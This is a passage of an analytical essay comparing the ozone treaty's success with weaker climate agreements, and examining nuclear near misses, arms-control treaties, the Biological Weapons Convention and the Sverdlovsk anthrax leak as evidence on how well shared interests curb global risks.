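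The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to act on CFCs and won a settlement that set a deadline for deciding on new rules. In March 1985, countries signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little more than research and cooperation.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. American satellites had recorded the same low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors. No model had predicted the loss. The ozone disappears because clouds form in the intense cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone rapidly when the sun returns.

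The discovery alarmed the public, but researchers did not publish conclusive evidence that CFCs caused the hole until after countries had agreed on a treaty. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the hole played no formal part in the talks. The United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the European Community preferred to freeze production. Some members of the Reagan administration opposed the American negotiators, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. The president's economic advisers calculated that the benefits of controls far exceeded the costs, which helped settle the argument.

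On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required members to cut their use of CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998–99.

### Why countries joined and stayed

The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's trade restrictions. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them or buying their goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that these rules changed what was in each country's interest.

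Suppose a country saves $100 million by staying outside the treaty but loses $20 million in trade with each member. With three members, it loses only $60 million, so staying out pays. With six, it loses $120 million and would do better to join. The treaty therefore needed enough members at the start, and it could take effect only after at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of world consumption between them, had ratified it. The threat to restrict trade was also believable because members gained from carrying it out. Otherwise, factories might have moved to countries without controls.

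Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join unless richer countries helped to pay. In 1990 governments set up the Multilateral Fund to do this. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised $80 million more if both countries joined. Both had joined by 1992.

Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds everyone without further ratification. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. Two years later they moved the date to 1996 for richer countries, and poorer countries stopped in 2010. Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, called the treaty a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

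Strengthening the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals mattered as much as introducing them. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues modelled how many people would develop skin cancer each year in northern Europe and the United States under different limits.

| Rules | Modelled effect on new skin cancer cases per year |
|---|---|
| No controls | Up to four times as many by 2100 |
| Montreal Protocol as signed in 1987 | Up to twice as many by 2100 |
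| After the 1992 changes | A peak increase of almost 10%, around 2060 |

If governments had congratulated themselves in 1987 and stopped there, the treaty would have failed.

### Recovery and the world avoided

The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*). In November 2026 NASA projected that the Antarctic recovery would come in the 2070s. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, 2026, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*).

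A single year shows little about this recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusually strong winds around the Antarctic kept the air cold. The decline in ozone-destroying chemicals is steadier. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reports that their level above the Antarctic has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) includes an estimate that the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

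Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues (2009) estimated what the treaty had prevented by simulating a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and a person in Washington could get sunburnt in about five minutes. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. A later study in *Nature*, which The New Indian Express cites, found that without controls the world would have been about 2.5°C warmer by the end of the century. Part of that warming would have come from ultraviolet damage to plants, which would have stored less carbon.

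These models show how dangerous CFCs were, but they probably exaggerate what the treaty achieved. Growth of 3% a year would quadruple production in 47 years, and people would surely have objected long before sunlight became strong enough to burn them in five minutes. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries had cut their use of CFCs between 1986 and 1989 by more than the treaty yet required, and that richer countries had generally cut more. They argued that countries were acting largely in their own interests and that the treaty was more symbolic than it seemed.

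The finding that early cuts were voluntary is the best evidence in the ozone case that concern for the common good will get risks calculated and mitigated. However, companies and governments that expected the treaty to tighten also had reason to cut early, and three years of data are too few to tell whether they acted for that reason or for the common good. Early voluntary cuts also don't explain why poorer countries gave up CFCs later, with money from the fund.

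### Keeping CFCs out of the air

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the US government's atmospheric agency, reported that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was making CFC-11 illegally.

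When the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers in China, 18 admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders, and global emissions that year fell back to about their earlier level. Some of the illegal gas remains in foam, and South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track* reports that Montzka thought it could delay recovery by a few more years if the amount is large.

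Detecting the cheating took about six years, and the monitors happened to be downwind. Few stations cover South America, Africa or much of Asia, so a similar factory elsewhere might escape notice for longer. But the treaty's members had kept paying for measurements after the problem seemed solved, which the Public Health Service failed to do for leaded petrol.

The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. But according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that this use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% leaks. At that rate, recovery between the tropics and the poles would be delayed by about seven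 years, to around 2073. This date probably refers to the decline of the chemicals rather than to the amount of ozone, so it doesn't replace the estimate of 2040.

Governments discussed these exempt uses in November 2025 but postponed a decision, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). A year later they agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, of which only $360 million was new money, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*. The total is 28% less than the $965 million for the previous three years. The treaty's experts had estimated that the fund needed at least $1.23 billion, allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports. The treaty's success may be making it harder to fund the work that keeps the risk under control.

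### Early warnings and weak promises on climate

The warnings about CO₂ are much older. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal could warm the planet, and scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1965. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the CO₂ in the air would eventually raise temperatures by 1.5–4.5°C. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues (2023) found that between 1977 and 2003 scientists at the oil company Exxon projected an average warming of about 0.2°C per decade, close to what happened, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty.

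In 1992 countries agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required richer countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It set no limits for China, India or other developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that left them out or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

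Barrett argues that Kyoto also had no effective way to enforce its targets. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or by leaving, as Canada did. The countries that stayed met their combined target, though mainly because industry in the former Soviet bloc had collapsed after 1990.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Unlike the ozone treaty, the agreement lets each country choose its own contribution and has no penalty for falling short. Almost every country joined. The United States left, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

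Global greenhouse gas emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent in 2025, according to UNEP's Emissions Gap Report of October 2026. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that this is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference too small to show whether emissions have peaked. UNEP now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.6°C. In its most ambitious scenario, warming reaches 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, with about a 50% chance of success. Current pledges fall far short of that scenario.

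| Year | Cut needed in the most ambitious scenario | Cut if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

Both columns compare emissions with those of 2025. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Keeping the latest pledges would lower this to 2.6°C, and meeting every additional net-zero target as well would lower it to about 2.1°C.

These projections are still lower than the 3–3.5°C of warming UNEP expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. CO₂ emissions grew an average of 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025, compared with 1.7% in the previous decade, and 40 countries have cut their emissions while their economies grew, according to HeadTopics' *Emisiones globales de CO2 suben en 2026 pese al descenso del petróleo* (2026) ("Global CO₂ emissions rise in 2026 despite the fall in oil").

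Cheaper clean energy is a large part of the reason projected warming has fallen. The cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, and batteries became cheaper at a similar pace. Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) attributes the drop in UNEP's projection of warming under current policies, from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, to the spread of solar panels and electric cars.

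Some of the apparent progress is not real, because changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that fall (Mail & Guardian's *Off target*, 2025). Projected warming under countries' pledges then rose from 2.3–2.5°C in 2025 to 2.6°C in 2026, which NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes to the American withdrawal and to higher estimates of past emissions. CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels are likely to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but partly because the Iran war disrupted oil supplies. Forest and peat fires have more than offset this, so total CO₂ emissions are still rising, to an expected 43.3 billion tonnes (ZDFheute's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, "Global CO₂ emissions are rising", 2026).

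In his "argument for hope", Luke Muehlhauser counted the large sums spent on climate change as evidence that leaders respond to visible dangers. Leaders did respond, and the worst projections now look less likely. But they had clear warnings by 1979, and 47 years later emissions have not begun a sustained fall.

### What each treaty was worth to the United States

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the treaties and argued that the American government had followed the national interest both times. For ozone he used the EPA's analysis from the late 1980s, which Barrett also discusses. It covered American costs and benefits in 1985 dollars, and most of the benefits came from preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. For Kyoto he used an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer (2000).

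| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, everyone complies | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $170 |
| Same cuts by the United States alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol, everyone complies | $12 billion | $325 billion | $0.04 |

On these figures, the United States should have cut CFCs even if no other country did. It would fit almost perfectly Mancur Olson's exception for a large group member that gains enough to pay for a public good alone. The ozone figures would have to be wrong by a factor of 65 to change that conclusion. They may well be too high, since they depend on predictions for almost two centuries and on the value of lives in the distant future. A more recent EPA model estimated that the strengthened treaty would prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans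 born between 1890 and 2100. Even so, it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make the treaty not worth its cost.

Other countries' interests also differed between the two problems. People with fair skin are most likely to get skin cancer from extra ultraviolet light, and many of them lived in the countries that made most of the CFCs. By contrast, economists expected warming to do the most damage in places such as India and Africa, which had released little CO₂.

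The Kyoto figures are a weaker guide to whether action on climate is worthwhile. The benefits are tiny partly because Kyoto's limits ran only until 2012 and left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest. A treaty that began with those limits and then strengthened them might have looked very different. Estimates of the damage have also risen sharply. In 2023 the EPA put the worldwide harm from one extra tonne of CO₂ at about $190. This was many times the value in Nordhaus and Boyer's model, partly because the EPA gave more weight to the future. By that estimate, a country that counted harm to everyone should make any cut that costs less than $190 a tonne. But Olson's problem remains, because a country that counts only its own losses would still leave most of those cuts to others.

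### Was ozone simply easier?

Many people explain the contrast by saying that ozone was the easier problem, and on most measures it was.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated American cost of the first binding treaty | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Substitutes | Chemicals and methods for a limited set of products | New sources of energy for almost the whole economy |
| Producers | About 20 companies made most CFCs | Many more, but 57 companies and state producers account for 80% of recent fossil CO₂ |
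| Visibility of harm | A hole on satellite maps, and a feared link to cancer | Gradual warming, and disasters that also have other causes |
| American interest in acting alone | Strong | Weak |

Producers of CFCs and fossil fuels differ far more in their dependence on the product than in their number. The figure for the number of fossil fuel producers comes from the research group InfluenceMap, which looked at emissions from 2016 to 2022. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the replacements. An oil company or a state such as Saudi Arabia earns much of its income from fossil fuels, which still supply about 80% of the world's energy.

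Ozone depletion did not look easy to solve before the treaty. Industry representatives said that $135 billion worth of American equipment depended on CFCs and that many uses had no good substitutes. DuPont had found some promising chemicals in the 1970s but stopped searching around 1980, when new federal regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986, with the EPA's deadline approaching and Congress considering controls, American producers supported an international limit on CFCs. DuPont now said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

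Companies that used CFCs moved away from them just as quickly. In January 1988, four months after the treaty, the telephone company AT&T announced that a solvent made from a substance in orange peel could clean many of its circuit boards. The electronics manufacturer Nortel spent about $1 million to stop using CFC solvents and saved about $4 million.

The official cost estimates fell as well. Eban Goodstein and Hart Hodges (1997), in *Polluted Data*, report that in 1988 the EPA expected a 50% cut in CFCs to cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal was to eliminate them by 1996, yet the estimate had dropped 31%, to $2.45. A stricter target should normally cost more per kilogram, since companies make the cheapest cuts first. The most likely explanation is that people had begun to look seriously for alternatives.

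Ozone was easy partly because industry expected regulation. DuPont's behaviour is the clearest evidence, because the political outlook changed between 1980 and 1986 while the company and the chemicals stayed the same. New science can't easily explain DuPont's shift in 1986, since the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. Science seems to have mattered more in March 1988. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was declining over much of the northern hemisphere too, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

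Commercial motives may have been just as important. A global limit on CFCs would raise prices, protect DuPont from foreign competitors and create demand for new chemicals that few companies could make. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered, but DuPont could profit from safer chemicals only after governments had made CFCs hard to sell.

Solar power developed in a similar way. Germany and other governments paid high prices for solar electricity when it made little commercial sense, and Chinese manufacturers, supported by their own government, then greatly expanded production. Climate policy, like ozone policy, thus made its own problem easier to solve. The change took much longer, though, and cheap solar panels don't close coal plants that their owners have already paid for or replace the fuel in ships.

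The history of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) helps separate these explanations. Companies adopted HFCs as substitutes for CFCs because they don't destroy ozone, but many of them warm the planet thousands of times more than the same weight of CO₂. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFC use by about 80% over three decades, which could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment.

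HFCs contribute to climate change, a harm that is delayed, uncertain and not visible on a map as the ozone hole is. Countries still reached the Kigali agreement on HFCs, which suggests that the invisibility of the harm is not the main obstacle to agreement. Other conditions were favorable. HFCs have few producers, and American companies had already patented replacements and lobbied for the agreement. The Multilateral Fund already existed to help poorer countries, and the agreement included a ban, due to start in 2033, on trading HFCs with countries that stay outside it. In 2022 the US Senate approved Kigali by 69 votes to 27, although it had opposed the terms of Kyoto by 95 votes to none.

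## Nuclear and biological weapons

The leaders who could start a nuclear war would be among its first targets, so they have a strong selfish reason to prevent one. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recalls that many people at the start of the nuclear age expected a catastrophe soon unless countries banned the bomb or put it under international control. Countries did neither, and the catastrophe has not come. People who trust a shared interest in survival can cite these 81 years as evidence, if good management rather than luck explains them.

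### What 81 years without nuclear war can prove

If nuclear war has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 85 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% | 57% |
| 3% | 8% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

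The record so far without a nuclear war is strong evidence only against risks above about 3.6% a year, because with risks that high there was less than a 5% chance of avoiding one for this long. It is little help in telling a risk of 1% a year from one of 1 in 100 million. The engineer Martin Hellman would accept the lower risk, which he compares to that of an extinction-level asteroid. At 1% a year, he points out, a child born today who lives to 85 will more likely than not see a nuclear war.

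The years without nuclear war should still lower people's estimates of the risk a little. Suppose somebody in 1945 had thought yearly risks of 0.1%, 1% and 3% equally likely, for an average of 1.4%. After 81 years without nuclear war, the probabilities of those figures would be 64%, 31% and 6%, and the average would be about 0.5%. That is less than half the original estimate but still alarming, and it doesn't account for the fact that people can only count the years they survived.

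The risk of nuclear war changes from year to year. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If the chance of nuclear war was one in three that year and 0.1% in each of the other 80, the world had a 62% chance of reaching 2026 without one. A long peace is therefore compatible with leaders having once taken a grave risk. Such crises have been rare, so researchers also look for evidence in near misses.

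### Four near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo, and dropping explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The head of the submarine's radio-interception group describes the scene in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were nearly flat, the temperature had passed 45°C, and men were fainting in the foul air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought that war might have begun. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, but then got his anger under control, consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and surfaced.

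Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the story differently, according to the National Security Archive (2022), an American research institute that collects declassified documents. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced when American searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

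Little else stood in the way of a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that naval crews had custody of their nuclear weapons at sea, and that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorised use. But the evidence for what happened is poor. Soviet commanders left the incident out of their report that winter, and the public heard nothing about it until 1995. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but he avoided discussing his own role in his only known public account, given in 1997. He said only that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have wondered whether the aircraft was really attacking.

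The false alarm of 9 November 1979 is much better documented. Screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a huge Soviet strike. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Newspapers blamed a training tape loaded by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software for testing the computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

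The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers had noticed contradictions within about a minute. For example, the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and detected nothing. It took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. Brown concluded that "the systems worked as designed" and assured Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert.

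Brown was defending his own department, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, contradicts him on this last point. It reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The most famous detail is also uncertain. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken at 3 a.m. with news that 2,200 missiles were coming, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that they were not. The National Security Archive and the Arms Control Association both connect this call with the software fault of November 1979. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the start of that alarm shortly before 9 a.m., which doesn't fit a 3 a.m. call.

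Three more false alarms came within two weeks in May and June 1980, and Brown traced them all to a single computer component. After the second, on 3 June, engineers changed the program to recognise the error, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) acknowledges that the change did not catch the error immediately when it recurred three days later. A 46-cent computer chip was the main suspected cause, though it did not fail again in tests. NORAD had learned to keep its fighters on the ground, but American bomber crews still started their engines.

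The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations between the superpowers were tense. A satellite system reported several missiles rising from the United States because its software had misread unusual lighting. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable.

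The Arms Control Association gives Petrov's later account, in which he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig, relying on interviews and on histories by Soviet officers, thinks the computers had already sent it to the General Staff, as they had sent earlier alerts. Petrov's judgment helped, but his superiors would probably have recognised the alarm as false without him. If they had believed it, they would probably have issued only a preliminary command, which switched on the communication lines for a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing back. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

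He is even more doubtful about the incident of 25 January 1995, when a Russian radar picked up a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a nuclear launch, to talk to his commanders. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed this, and there is some evidence that officials only demonstrated the suitcase to him the day after the launch. Norway changed its notification procedures anyway.

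### Luck or good safeguards

In 2014 Chatham House, a British research institute, examined cases like these and concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had averted disaster several times, often by disobeying their instructions. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais disagreed in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), arguing that none of the incidents had come close to nuclear war, and that human caution and effective safeguards are enough to explain why no nuclear weapon has been used in war since 1945. The historian Francis Gavin writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. Hautecouverture adds in *Is there a nuclear world order?* (2026) that people tend to dramatise the danger whenever nuclear weapons are in the news.

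Tertrais's argument is the more convincing one for false alarms in peacetime. In all three cases people compared the warning with other evidence or with common sense, and no government came close to launching. Podvig reports that Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a collision with a large asteroid. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake.

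That one exception is a reason not to rely on any single officer. The safeguards were also less independent than they look. Petrov and his superiors could dismiss a strange signal because they all believed that a nuclear war would follow a long crisis, and there was no such crisis. In a real crisis everyone would lose that reassurance at once, just as one tsunami disabled nearly all the generators at Fukushima. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who has studied the American alarms, argues that they could have ended worse if relations with Moscow had been at breaking point or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment. Of the four cases, only B-59 happened in such a crisis, and it was also missing the most safeguards.

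The number of harmless alarms doesn't establish how likely an alarm is to lead to war either. If 100 serious alarms had all ended peacefully, the chance that an alarm leads to war could still be as high as 3%, because at that risk all 100 would end peacefully about 5% of the time. Nobody knows how many alarms there have been. The National Security Archive found another one, from October 1979, and described it in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that any public list will leave out cases that are still classified.

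Governments can also remove a safeguard that has worked. The Soviet Union could wait for explosions before retaliating because it expected enough of its missiles to survive a first strike. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned the option of using nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way, although Podvig doubts that the real procedure has changed much. Benoît Pelopidas warns in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that confidence in the control of nuclear crises is itself a danger. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the US State Department, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

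### Controlling the bomb by agreement

Governments first tried to eliminate nuclear weapons in 1946. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international agency should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added that countries that broke the rules must face punishment that no veto could block, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It abstained when the plan came to a vote that December, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

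*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews explanations for the failure of the Baruch Plan. One is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Others include the growing hostility between the two countries, secrecy, domestic politics and states' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Both governments could see that an arms race would be dangerous, but each considered it more dangerous to be the one without a bomb.

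Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading have been more successful. In 1963 Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear plants, in return for help with nuclear energy. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country has joined the treaty. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

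It is hard to tell how much of the difference between 9 and 20 is due to the treaty. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", so his figure was a warning meant to produce action. Many countries probably never wanted a bomb enough to pay for one, and American pressure and promises of protection helped to stop South Korea and Taiwan. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea left and built a bomb, and inspectors overlooked a secret programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. Still, the outcome was far better than well-informed people had feared, and it took much deliberate work.

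Self-interest helped produce the treaty. According to one study in Hatz's review, it became possible only when the two superpowers could each destroy the other and both benefited from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Mancur Olson's theory would predict this, because two countries with so much at stake had reason to make most of the effort themselves.

The superpowers were slower to limit their own weapons. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the American and Russian reductions to a series of treaties between the two countries. The end of the Cold War made those treaties much easier to agree on, and in 1991 the two presidents also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The cuts reduced the damage a war could do, but it is less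 clear that they made war less likely. The remaining warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

The last of these treaties, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia then refused to resume them, and it suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 Russia offered to respect the main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but did not accept the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

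No treaty now limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but China argues that its arsenal is far smaller than the others, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia wants British and French weapons to count too, and France plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, "Russia warns of a dangerous gap").

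In November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. According to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had said the same about nuclear war in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. If Sputnik's report is right, the three leaders agree that preventing nuclear war serves the common good, but they still have no limits on their weapons.

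### A ban without inspectors

Biological weapons were easier to renounce. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attacks and because cheap biological weapons might one day help poorer countries threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

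The Biological Weapons Convention allows its members to keep germs for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines, but gives nobody the power to check that they comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia and previously the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. Inspection would be difficult in any case. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a country that destroys its stock can regrow it from a few surviving cells.

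The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on a large scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business while secretly developing weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that 60,000 people worked on the whole Soviet programme at its height. By his account, they turned smallpox into a weapon after the Soviet Union had helped to eradicate the disease.

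In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid their notes and tissue samples, which showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. In 1992 the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each victim had been. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from a military laboratory, in the direction the wind had blown on 2 April. Livestock had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. The team counted at least 66 deaths and estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores.

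American officials suspected the truth by 1980 but could not prove it, and some Western scientists, including Meselson, found the story about meat plausible for a time. The programme carried on for more than a decade after the accident. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed its scale when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had justified their work by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no evidence of cheating. Besides catching violations, verification might therefore have removed one of the reasons for them, although the Soviet military had others.

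In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which negotiators had worked on for six years. American officials argued that it would not catch determined cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. New talks on strengthening the convention began after a conference in 2022. Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The treaty has probably still done some good. Governments no longer boast of biological weapons, and no country is known to have made a large attack with them since the Second World War. But soldiers also find such weapons slow and unpredictable, so the treaty is not the only reason for this restraint.

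### Escapes from laboratories

Sverdlovsk was unusual because the laboratory was making a weapon, but germs have also escaped from people trying to protect public health. The last person known to have died of smallpox, Janet Parker, was a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. She fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, and investigators never established for certain how the virus reached her. Governments then agreed to keep the virus in only a few secure laboratories. But in 2014, workers clearing a storeroom near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, some still alive.

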